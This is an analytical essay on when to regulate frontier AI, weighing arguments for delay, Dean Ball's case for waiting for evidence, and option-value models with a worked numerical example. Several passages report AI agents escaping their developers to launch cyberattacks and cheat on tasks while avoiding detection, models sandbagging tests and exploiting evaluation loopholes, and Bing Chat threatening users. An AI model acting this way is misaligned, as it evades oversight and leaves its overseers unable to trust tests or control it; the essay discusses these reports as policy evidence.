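On the other hand, governments can use power over AI without a new safety law. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily moved to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, as Kahn notes, and Congress had passed no frontier safety law at the time. A law could at least specify who may block a model, on what evidence, and how the developer can appeal. Lawmakers can also limit what the government does with AI. *When Power Writes the Rules* reports that Amodei has proposed closing surveillance loopholes and preventing the domestic use of autonomous weapons. The essay objects that these limits address the abuse of power, but not how AI gives some institutions more power. That objection seems right, and it applies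 to companies as much as to governments.

A short timeline probably strengthens this argument more than the other three. A blocking power enacted in 2027 would go to officials already in office or their immediate successors, and courts would have little time to define its limits before the technology became extremely valuable to control. But not enacting one may be worse, because a government that has no prepared powers when a disaster strikes is likely to take broad ones in a hurry.

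### The cost of slower progress

Caution can lead to deaths by delaying useful technology. Grace, who favors taking AI slowdowns seriously, gives the example of strep A vaccines. American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. If AI could cure most diseases, delaying it might lead to far more deaths.

Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, usually answer that even a small reduction in existential risk justifies a long delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years, because a vast number of people might one day live in space. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, rejects this argument for two reasons. He thinks nobody can predict the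 effects of a policy over such periods, and that people would never accept this kind of reasoning about housing or war. He also points out that an asteroid could end all intelligent life, whereas AI that killed humanity would survive and might build a civilization of its own. Humanity's death would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but the future might still have value. Critics reply that AI might not be conscious, in which case its civilization might be worth nothing, but Barnett doubts that only biological minds can matter morally.

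If Barnett is right, the comparison depends only on people alive now. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Arithmetic supports both judgments. About 60 million people die each year, and one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Even if AI prevented every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.75 points. A 90-day delay would need to reduce the risk by more than about 0.2 points.

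Barnett's opposition to slowing down rests mainly on the empirical claim that the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. He argues that planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer through widespread use rather than through pauses. That argument works well for technologies whose early accidents were survivable, but it does not help much if the first serious AI accident could cause human extinction.

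The safety benefit of a delay also depends on what researchers learn during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in which existing systems remain dangerous. If that danger starts at *w* per month and new safety knowledge reduces it at a rate *m*, a pause of *d* months adds *w*(1 − e^(−*md*))/*m* to the total hazard, but people are better protected once development resumes. If researchers learn nothing, the pause adds *wd* and brings no benefit. Similarly, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

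In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what timing would be best for existing people and finds that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting." But for many settings of his models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). If developers are competing, someone would probably have to enforce that pause. Bostrom's result is therefore a better argument against slowing research than against a legal power to hold back a finished model.

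A year of delay would probably be more useful if transformative AI were due in 2028 than if it were due in 2045, because safety researchers will have finished less of their work by the earlier date. Roughly as many people would die during that year in either case. The forgone-benefits argument is therefore weaker on short timelines, unless delay improves safety by almost nothing.

### Delay and standing opposition

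People who argue for delay name a date or condition at which they would accept rules, while people with a standing objection do not. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's position in 2023 and 2024 was an argument for delay, because the company dropped it when new evidence came. Someone who opposes any AI regulator because they expect officials to abuse their power has no reason to accept one in 2028.

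An objection that does not depend on timing may well be correct. But anyone who holds it has to defend it as a permanent view, and cannot fairly ask others to wait for evidence that would not affect the objection.

Some cases are hard to classify. The race argument is an argument for delay if the person making it would accept rules once China adopted similar ones, but in practice it is a standing objection if they are sure China never will. In October, Sacks named a condition about a bill's scope that lawmakers could meet immediately. But Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29* that a month earlier Sacks had told the labs to slow down on their own if they wanted to and to stop pretending they needed permission.

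An essay from the libertarian Cato Institute, written soon after the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, opposes AI regulation mainly for reasons that do not depend on timing, though part of it reads like a case for waiting. The author writes that AI is still in the "early stages of its evolution" and that its path is too uncertain for comprehensive regulation. But the author also argues that regulating AI to make it safe is "a feckless errand" because capabilities will advance regardless, that rules would help China and entrench large companies, and that existing laws can handle much of the possible harm. These reasons would still apply as AI matured, and they support the same recommendation without the appeal to uncertainty. The author does say that any major federal rules should come from Congress rather than from executive orders, but never says what lawmakers would need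 to learn before passing them.

This judgment applies to one essay, not to everyone at Cato. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (November 2026), Londono, also writing for Cato, welcomed the chance for "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns".

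## Waiting for evidence of danger

People who want to wait until AI proves dangerous have said what would justify regulation, so events can test their argument. Dean Ball argued for waiting in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in 2024, while California was considering SB 1047. He thought the bill was premature and wanted lawmakers to wait for clearer evidence that AI models could cause a catastrophe. They could then, he argued, fit the law to the risks that seemed most likely. The evidence would also push the federal government to act, which he thought was better suited than a state to regulate frontier AI.

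### Ball's three beliefs

Supporters of SB 1047 replied that lawmakers who waited for proof would act too late. Ball answered that this fear makes sense only to someone who holds three beliefs together:

1. Models will leap from being nearly harmless to being able to cause a catastrophe, meaning something like $500 million in damage.
2. Nobody will control those models properly. They might be open-source from the start, so that anyone can download them. Companies that keep their models private might guard them badly, or open-source developers might quickly match them. Or a malicious actor might build one.
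3. Policymakers will stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the leap the most believable of the three. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target's size and value than on the attacker's skill, so a model that learned to find weak points in valuable systems could quickly become very dangerous. He worried somewhat less about biological weapons, because making one also takes equipment and physical work.

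He doubted that dangerous models would be out of control. Companies such as OpenAI can monitor their customers and cut off abusers. A customer who wanted help with a weapon would first have to get around the model's safeguards, and the company could detect the attempts. Meta and Mistral, which released open-source models, had to answer to investors, employees and a public that was watching them. A hostile government might build a dangerous model itself, but a California law could not stop it.

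Ball also did not expect governments to be indifferent. During the pandemic, the federal government took control of much of the economy and daily life within weeks. He thought it could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over private industry, to seize every frontier laboratory's computers, intellectual property "and even the office furniture".

### Whether the fear needs all three

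Someone who held all three beliefs would have good reason to fear acting too late, but weaker beliefs would be enough. If lawmaking is slow, a law could come too late even without a sudden leap in capability. New York's RAISE Act needs about 18 months from passage to take effect, so a capability that grew steadily over one year would arrive before a law like it applied. A model could also escape control in ways Ball did not list. Thieves could steal it, or it could act against its developer's instructions before any customer had used it.

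Even alarmed policymakers could disagree about what to do, or act quickly and choose badly. Ball's examples show that a government can move fast in an emergency. But his main reason for waiting was that evidence would allow a more precise law, and emergency powers are rarely precise.

It also matters how unlikely the combination is. Suppose each of the three beliefs has an even chance of being true. The chance that all are true is one in eight if they are independent, and could be as high as one in two if they tend to be true together. Ball would presumably choose lower numbers. But he concluded only that the combination was unlikely, and even an unlikely catastrophe may justify a precaution if the burden is small enough. To complete the argument, he would have to compare the risk of waiting with the burden the bill would impose.

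### The concession about short timelines

Ball conceded at the end of the essay that if AGI is coming soon and models are about to gain radically new capabilities, "we may well need a novel policy regime", but he left that subject for another day. Earlier, he had warned that AI progress might stall, as it had several times before. So he was not telling people with short timelines to wait. Anyone who uses his essay to argue that they should has to supply their own argument for waiting even if AGI is near.

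He supplied some of it himself in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that runs a podcast. By then he thought general superintelligence was probably five to ten years away, perhaps a little longer, which is close to a short timeline. He still opposed most proposed AI regulation, but he supported SB 53.

Ball gave several reasons for treating the two California bills differently. Late amendments had improved SB 1047, and he had come to understand its supporters better. About a month after those amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that worked through problems step by step before answering. He used it a little and concluded that superhuman coding or mathematics was not far off.

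The model was evidence of how fast AI was improving, which was enough to justify a light rule. It was not evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, which he had asked for in 2024. On Lawfare's podcast after the veto of SB 1047, he had already called transparency about safety plans a good idea for the industry.

Ball changed his mind quickly, but California still needed about 15 months from the veto of SB 1047 to bring SB 53 into force. Regulation takes time even when evidence persuades a skeptic almost at once. Ball thought little had been lost, since SB 1047 would not have prevented any catastrophe in the meantime. That is true, but the lack of a catastrophe in those months does not show that the law would have been useless as a precaution.

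Before supporting larger steps, Ball wanted to know more about what form AI would take. His example was continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills while working. Developers might achieve it by giving a model a very large working memory, and he thought this would not change governance much. Or they might build models that constantly rewrite themselves as they learn, which he thought would create entirely different risks. For instance, a test before release might reveal little about a model that kept changing afterward. He did not want to commit lawmakers to either assumption.

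He also set a higher standard of confidence for public policy than for his own decisions. He would bet money on his view of the future, but he would not make millions of people live under policies based on it if he was only 60 or 70 percent confident. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, compared this to a doctor who recommends one treatment to patients but would choose another for himself. Ball replied that he distrusted his own intuitions and that acting on them could do more harm than good. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence for rules that are burdensome or hard to reverse, but a weaker reason to reject rules that impose little burden, because doing nothing also affects millions of people.

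### The prediction against the events of 2026

Ball expected at least one of his three beliefs to turn out false, so they also serve as a forecast. The events of 2026 are a fair test of it, although the 18 months he allowed for a response have not yet passed.

He was mostly right that AI would not leap from harmless to catastrophic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a February assessment that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes earlier warning signs. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that they would help novices develop biological weapons. Evidence also grew that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview then led Amodei to call for binding rules. In an essay reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government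 should block dangerous AI*, he warned that biological risks and serious risks from autonomous AI might soon follow. Lawmakers therefore had more than a year of warning signs, though for much of that time the evidence was ambiguous.

Ball was less accurate in predicting that developers would keep control. *AISN #79*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped and carried out cyberattacks in the summer of 2026. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, the computer scientist said that agents had escaped to cheat on their tasks and had tried to avoid detection. These incidents were not the kind of catastrophe Ball had in mind. But his case for trusting companies had depended on their ability to monitor customers, and here the danger came from the companies' own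 systems before release.

The evidence of government indifference is mixed. The White House acted quickly, issuing an executive order on voluntary testing in June. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points to a clause stating that the order did not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Within weeks, the government had nevertheless asked Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their cyber capabilities. It also asked OpenAI to limit its preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

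This supports Ball's prediction that a government would use its existing powers if it felt threatened. But he disliked the result. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he argued that the voluntary program had become an involuntary licensing system. He wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but did not publish it, so outsiders still could not check what the government required.

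Ball proposed regulating laboratories instead of individual models. According to a summary by SmarterX, government-certified independent auditors would check whether each laboratory followed its own published safety framework. Ball announced in 2026 that he was joining OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. His employer would therefore be among the companies that such a law covered, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully but not evidence that it is wrong.

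Congress did not pass the evidence-based law Ball had hoped for. Some members demanded urgent action on the agents' attacks, but Roll Call reported that in mid-September Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on an AI bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar but was unsure it would make any progress. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch. By the end of the month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

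Congress may still act within Ball's 18-month window, which would end in December 2027 if it began in June 2026. Londono sees an appetite for strict AI regulation among members of the new Congress but expects that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Under Amodei's forecast, powerful AI could arrive by mid-2027, before the window ends.

Ball was therefore right that the government would react, but so far the evidence has led to improvised executive action rather than the better federal law he expected. California's frontier safety law, which legislators had passed the year before, was the only one in America with its main duties in force that summer.

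Relying on existing powers also has a drawback that Ball did not consider in 2024. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare the federal response to software that programmers keep patching instead of rebuilding. Each time the government stretches a law written for another purpose to cover AI, it solves an immediate problem but makes later regulation harder. They want Congress to rebuild the system and create an expert agency. Senator Josh Hawley made a more modest version of this point in September. He was glad the administration was already testing models informally but wanted a law to make sure the testing continued.

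### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem with waiting for evidence the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and the dilemma does not favor either side by itself. One of their examples supports Ball's caution. Some laws cover models based on the computing power used to train them, but developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions. A training threshold may therefore miss some of the most capable systems. Ball predicted in 2025 that such thresholds would "age really poorly". The state laws in California, New York and Illinois all use a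 training threshold.

Other parts of their analysis count against waiting. The dilemma arises because scientists do not understand AI systems well and developers know things about them that governments do not. But Bengio and colleagues also describe obstacles that remain after good evidence arrives. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Countries face a similar problem if they think others will not take the same precautions. And while the best models improve noticeably from month to month, major legislation usually takes years. In the autumn of 2026, for example, members of Congress had heard of the agents' attacks and still could not agree on a bill.

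A United Nations scientific panel described the same dilemma in a July 2026 press release, reported in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel wrote that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but their chance to act may have passed before that evidence becomes clear. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel, so this is not quite independent confirmation.

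Short timelines make the dilemma worse. If transformative AI were 30 years away, governments could spend five years collecting evidence and still have 25 to use it. If it is three years away, a five-year study will finish too late. Someone with short timelines who wants to wait for evidence should therefore be especially interested in getting it sooner.

### How much evidence to demand

Researchers have disagreed sharply about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt "highly committal" policies. They proposed four milestones for researchers and policymakers:

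- a classification of the ways AI could cause harm
- research on how much risk AI adds in each case
- a classification of possible policies
- a plan that matches policies to different conditions

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found these milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use. Researchers had arguably met the first one already, since a large database of AI risks existed. If nobody can tell when a milestone has been reached, opponents of regulation can always say it has not been reached.

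Casper and colleagues also argued that industries facing regulation have often used demands for more evidence to delay it, citing tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, companies promoted biased research and emphasized scientific disagreement long after there was good reason to act. They noted that five of the article's 17 authors had ties to AI companies, which it had not disclosed.

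This history shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who demands evidence does so. Casper and colleagues also chose cases where the danger turned out to be real. To learn how often early alarms are right, one would also have to count the false ones. Ties to industry are a good reason for disclosure, but they do not refute the argument.

The more useful part of their paper distinguishes "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules help people find out what they do not know.

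"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for policies that seek evidence of AI's risks, including registering frontier models, assessing their risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By its count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the United States had adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. American states have since added several, including incident reports and, in Illinois, outside audits.

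The process rules that Casper and colleagues propose go beyond disclosure. They include mandatory risk assessments by outside parties, which are substantive rules if "substantive" means anything beyond disclosure. Someone who accepts all 15 goals has therefore accepted fairly demanding regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this. They also address the objection that the information might lead to stricter laws, replying that it would do so only by persuading lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

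Bommasani became a lead writer of the report that Governor Newsom requested around the time he vetoed SB 1047. Newsom had justified the veto partly by saying that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) interpreted evidence broadly, counting simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as harms already observed. It also recommended "evidence-generating policy", including transparency requirements, outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

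The two camps ended up fairly close. Both support rules that would produce evidence and accept that waiting before imposing more restrictive ones can be reasonable. Bommasani and Stephen Casper were in the same writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The camps still seem to differ on how much evidence restrictive rules require and how suspicious to be of people who ask for more.

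Someone who expects transformative AI soon may be justified in waiting for more evidence of danger before restricting what developers do. But a lack of evidence does not justify opposing a rule that would help provide it at little expense to developers. A person who asks for more evidence and also opposes such a rule needs another reason, such as the fear that officials will misuse the information.

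### Why evidence may not arrive on its own

Ball's 2024 plan depended on signs of danger becoming visible without a new law. He pointed to companies' announcements about misuse and to Meta's published tests, and he thought the federal government would probably test OpenAI's next model before its release. The evidence may not appear, for two reasons.

One problem with waiting for evidence of danger is that developers hold most of it. They know what data they used, what went wrong in training and how their models did in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that companies keep much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as security. The leading companies also have internal models that are more capable than any outsiders can study, and training a comparable model would cost far more than independent researchers can afford.

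Companies may also have reasons not to collect evidence of danger. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer who reports a design flaw by email may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. They also describe how Microsoft fixed the problems with Bing Chat, a 2023 chatbot that sometimes threatened its users, but never published a report on their causes.

The incidents of 2026 show both the value and the limits of voluntary disclosure. OpenAI published an account of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and more details emerged later. But Mackenzie Arnold, managing director of US law and policy at the Institute for Law & AI, said on an expert panel about the incidents that voluntary reports had proved insufficient. Arnold wanted mandatory reporting, power to investigate serious incidents and more information about how companies use AI internally before the next major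 incident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers, also recommends that policymakers set up better reporting from frontier developers.

Tests may also miss the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In experiments, some models have deliberately performed worse on tests than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. A model could therefore have a dangerous ability that nobody finds before its release.

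If models can hide dangerous abilities during a test, passing it can be much weaker evidence of safety, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one in five new models is dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. If a model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20 percent to about 2 percent. Now suppose that half of the dangerous models recognize the test and hide what they can do. The test then catches only 45 percent of all dangerous models, and a model that passes still has about a 12 percent chance of being dangerous.

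This makes a lack of alarming test results a weaker reason to wait. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. Those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings about the tenth. An added difficulty with AI is that the system may behave well because it recognizes that someone is testing it.

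## The value of waiting, in formal terms

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if acting on it later is worth more than the protection lost in the meantime. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, starting with land use, where the irreversible step was construction.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain. In an invented example, a dam is worth 10 if the government builds it now and 9 if it builds next year. The valley that the dam would flood is worth 4 or 14, with equal odds, and the government will learn which within the year. The valley is worth 9 on average, so a government that compares averages builds now.

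A planner who waits does better. If the valley turns out to be worth 4, the planner builds a year late and gets 9. If it is worth 14, the planner keeps it. The average is 11.5, which is 1.5 more than building now would bring. Delay reduces the payoff from building by 1, but the information adds 2.5 to the expected payoff, because without it a planner who waited could expect only 9.

Economists call the 2.5 the quasi-option value. It is the value the information adds, without subtracting the losses from delay, so a positive quasi-option value does not by itself mean that waiting is right. Finance theorists have a related measure for postponed investments, and *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) compares the two.

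Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often. This holds even for a risk-neutral planner, so the case for waiting does not depend on a dislike of risk.

The argument depends on uncertainty, a step that is hard to reverse, and a chance to learn before taking it. The OECD includes all three in its account of cost-benefit analysis. If the government could remove the dam for free, it could build now and change its mind later. If it would never learn what the valley was worth, it would lose 1 by waiting and gain nothing.

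### Rinehart's case against AI bills

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), a post for the American Enterprise Institute, applies the same idea to AI law. Rinehart thinks the gap between technology and law is often a reason to hold back, since "there is value in waiting to see where problems arise." In finance, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. He argues that regulators hold a similar option, because they can act now or wait until they know more. The flexibility that lawmakers give up by passing a new rule therefore counts against it.

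This is a real drawback of early rules, and their supporters often ignore it. But Rinehart treats the law as the irreversible step, whereas Arrow, Fisher and Henry treated the dam or the road that way. Their argument therefore favored protecting nature while people learned, and his favors leaving developers alone while lawmakers learn.

Regulating and waiting can both be hard to reverse. The OECD points out that the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy may each be irreversible. Climate change is the standard example. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for about a century, but a country that builds equipment to control pollution cannot get its money back if the damage turns out to be small. Option value is then a reason both to wait and to act early, and its net effect depends on which mistake is larger and harder to undo.

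A bad AI law might burden companies for years, and legislatures often find repeal difficult. But they can repeal a law, whereas nobody can bring back people killed by a biological weapon or recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded. Rinehart's post accounts for how a rule reduces flexibility, but not for how an AI disaster would reduce it.

He does answer the worry that society cannot wait. More than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents are already relevant to AI, and consumer protection and product recall powers also exist, so waiting to pass a new statute does not leave people unprotected. This is a good answer for fraud or faulty products, but a weaker one for a model that escapes from its developer before anyone sells it.

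Rinehart adds that the federal government should handle speculative risks, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention." Detection helps only if someone is looking and enough time remains to respond. A reporting duty would help meet the first condition, so his argument seems compatible with one.

### Does expecting to learn justify less caution?

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) works out when expecting to know more later is a reason to do more now, even though it sounds like a reason to do less.

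In Gollier and colleagues' model, people consume a product that may be toxic, and the damage depends on their total consumption over two periods. Between the periods, scientists learn more about the product's toxicity. Gollier and colleagues compared two societies that face the same risk, but scientists will learn more in one than in the other, and asked which society should consume less in the first period.

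Expecting to learn more has two opposite effects on how careful people are today. They will be able to adjust their later consumption to the true danger, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to be careful now. But their future also becomes more variable, because they will expose themselves more after good news and cut back after bad news. People who save more when the future is less certain will respond to that variability by being more careful now.

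The balance depends on two features of *v*(*x*), the value people place on consumption *x*. Absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much they dislike gambles. Absolute prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how strongly they save against uncertainty. For small risks, or risks with only two possible levels of damage, better information justifies more caution now if and only if *P* is greater than 2*A*.

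Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, with a coefficient γ. Then *A* = γ/*x* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*x*, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. According to Gollier and colleagues, estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, and a value of about 30 would be needed to explain the historical returns on shares. Most of that range is above 1, where expecting to learn justifies less caution today if nothing is irreversible.

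Irreversible damage adds a separate reason for caution. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, Gollier and colleagues found that better information cut early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not undo their earlier exposure. With γ = 2 the two effects opposed each other, so early consumption could rise or fall. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favors caution more widely than economists had recognized, though not when people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

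The theorem compares a society that will learn more with one that will learn less. It implies that "we will know more later" cannot settle the dispute about AI rules, because the same fact can support acting sooner. It does not determine how cautious either society should be.

### A worked example

A simpler model brings in the time it takes to make a law. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a coming AI system is dangerous (*p* = 0.1). If it is dangerous and no rule is in force, it does harm *H* = 100. A rule costs *C* = 2. If lawmakers draft the rule now, it prevents 40 percent of the harm (*e*₀ = 0.4). If they draft it after a warning, they know what it should target, and it prevents 80 percent (*e*₁ = 0.8), provided it takes effect in time. Let *s* be the chance that it takes effect in time, meaning that warning time exceeds lead time.

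If lawmakers act now, they pay 2 and reduce the expected harm from 10 to 6, for a total of 8. If they wait, they pay for a rule only when a warning comes in time, and the expected total is 10 − 7.8*s*. Waiting is better when

*C*(1 − *ps*) > *pH*(*e*₀ − *s e*₁).

The left side is the expected cost that waiting saves, and the right side is the protection it gives up. With these numbers, waiting is the better policy if *s* is above about 26 percent, so it can be better even if the later rule would miss almost three-quarters of the dangerous cases. This is because waiting saves the cost of the rule in the 90 percent of cases where there is no danger, and a rule written after a warning works twice as well as one written now.

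That calculation assumes that lawmakers who act early cannot revise their rule. Suppose they can revise it after a warning, at no extra cost and as quickly as they could have passed a new one. The expected total for acting early then falls to 8 − 4*s*, and waiting is better only if *s* is above about 53 percent. If the revision costs as much as the original rule, that threshold drops only to 50 percent. Much of the case for waiting therefore depends on the assumption that early rules are hard to change.

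To estimate *s*, suppose that after a warning, harm that has not yet occurred has the same chance of occurring each month. Warning time then follows an exponential distribution, and *s* = e^(−*L*/*m*), where *L* is the lead time and *m* is the average warning time. The last three columns show the expected total of costs and harm, so lower is better.

| Average warning time | Lead time | *s* | Wait | Act now, no revision | Act now, revise after warning |
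|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3 years | 55% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| 2 years | 3 years | 22% | 8.3 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| 2 years | 1 year | 61% | 5.3 | 8.0 | 5.6 |

With an average of five years of warning, waiting is narrowly the best option. With two years, it is worse than either a fixed or a revisable rule, but cutting the lead time to one year makes it the best again. In general, waiting beats a fixed rule if the average warning time is more than about 0.7 times the lead time, and beats a revisable rule if it is more than about 1.6 times the lead time.

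The revisable rule's loss is at most 0.3 higher than waiting's in the rows where waiting does better, and more than 1 lower in the row where waiting does worse. Someone who did not know which row applied would probably choose the revisable rule.

The results are sensitive to *p* and *H*. If the chance of danger is 5 percent, the expected benefit of an early fixed rule barely covers its cost, and waiting is better whenever a warning has any chance of coming in time. At 20 percent, *s* must exceed 38 percent for waiting to beat a fixed rule and 79 percent for it to beat a revisable one. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, those thresholds rise to about 48 and 95 percent. The larger the possible catastrophe, the less the cost of the rule matters, and the harder it is to justify going without a rule that lawmakers could improve later.

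The example also makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The early rule takes effect before any harm. If it had only a 75 percent chance of doing so, waiting would beat a fixed rule once *s* passed 13 percent. But *s* would then probably be lower too.
- Lawmakers act on every warning. If they ignored half of them, the 55 percent in the first row would fall to 27 percent.
- Warnings come only when the danger is real. False alarms would make waiting more expensive, because lawmakers would sometimes pay for rules they did not need.
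- The early rule teaches lawmakers nothing. If operating it showed them what to require, or produced warnings sooner, acting early would look better.

A person's forecast affects the example mainly through *s*, because someone who expects the harm within two years cannot expect a warning five years before it. With a three-year lead time, that person should generally prefer to act now. They could defend waiting by arguing that lawmakers would respond much faster, that the danger is unlikely, or that an early rule would prevent very little.

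### Why faster progress can favor delay

Rapid progress can weaken an early rule by making it obsolete. If the early rule in the example prevented only 20 percent of the harm, it would be worth no more than it cost, and waiting would be the better choice even if warnings came late.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) studies a similar problem, when a company should adopt AI. The paper is about business decisions rather than law, and Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI. A company can install AI now, run a small pilot, or wait. A system installed now will capture only a fraction ρ of later improvements, because getting the rest would require paying for a new installation. If the company waits, it can see how good AI has become before deciding whether to buy.

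Better prospects for AI raise the value of both choices. They raise the value of waiting by more if

*k* × Pr(adopting later will pay) > ρ(*k* + *d*),

where *k* is the company's existing ability to use AI and *d* is what it would learn by installing AI now. Tewari's illustrative values are *k* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.2. If adopting later has a 75 percent chance of paying off, faster progress favors waiting whenever today's system would capture less than 60 percent of future improvements. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox", since progress makes AI more valuable but can make it less attractive to install now.

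For a regulator, ρ would be how much of a rule's usefulness remains as AI changes. A law that names particular tests might have a low ρ, while a duty to take reasonable care, or to follow a safety framework that the company keeps up to date, should have a higher one. A person with short timelines can therefore use the paradox to argue against detailed rules, as Anthropic did in 2023 and 2024, but it is a much weaker argument against flexible ones.

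The paradox doesn't favor doing nothing, either. In one of Tewari's examples, with strong expected progress and ρ = 0.2, a pilot is worth 0.73, waiting 0.16 and full installation 0.02. The pilot is worth the most because it builds skills that the company can use whichever system it buys later. Lawmakers could do something similar by requiring incident reports or running a testing program before they decide what to prohibit.

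Regulation differs from the company's decision in two ways. A company that waits misses some profit, but society might suffer irreversible harm while lawmakers wait. Tewari's company can also install AI as soon as it sees the improvement, with no lead time. For a legislature that needs three years to act, faster progress makes an early rule less useful but also makes a later one more likely to come too late.

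### Slowing the technology while people learn

Several economists apply option value to AI itself, as Arrow and Fisher did to the dam. They ask how fast society should adopt AI while still learning about its dangers.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that a new technology can spread to every sector of the economy and makes output grow faster than the old one. The technology may also turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, and some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe, and they learn at the same rate however widely they use it.

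Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as its confidence grows. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2 percent to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

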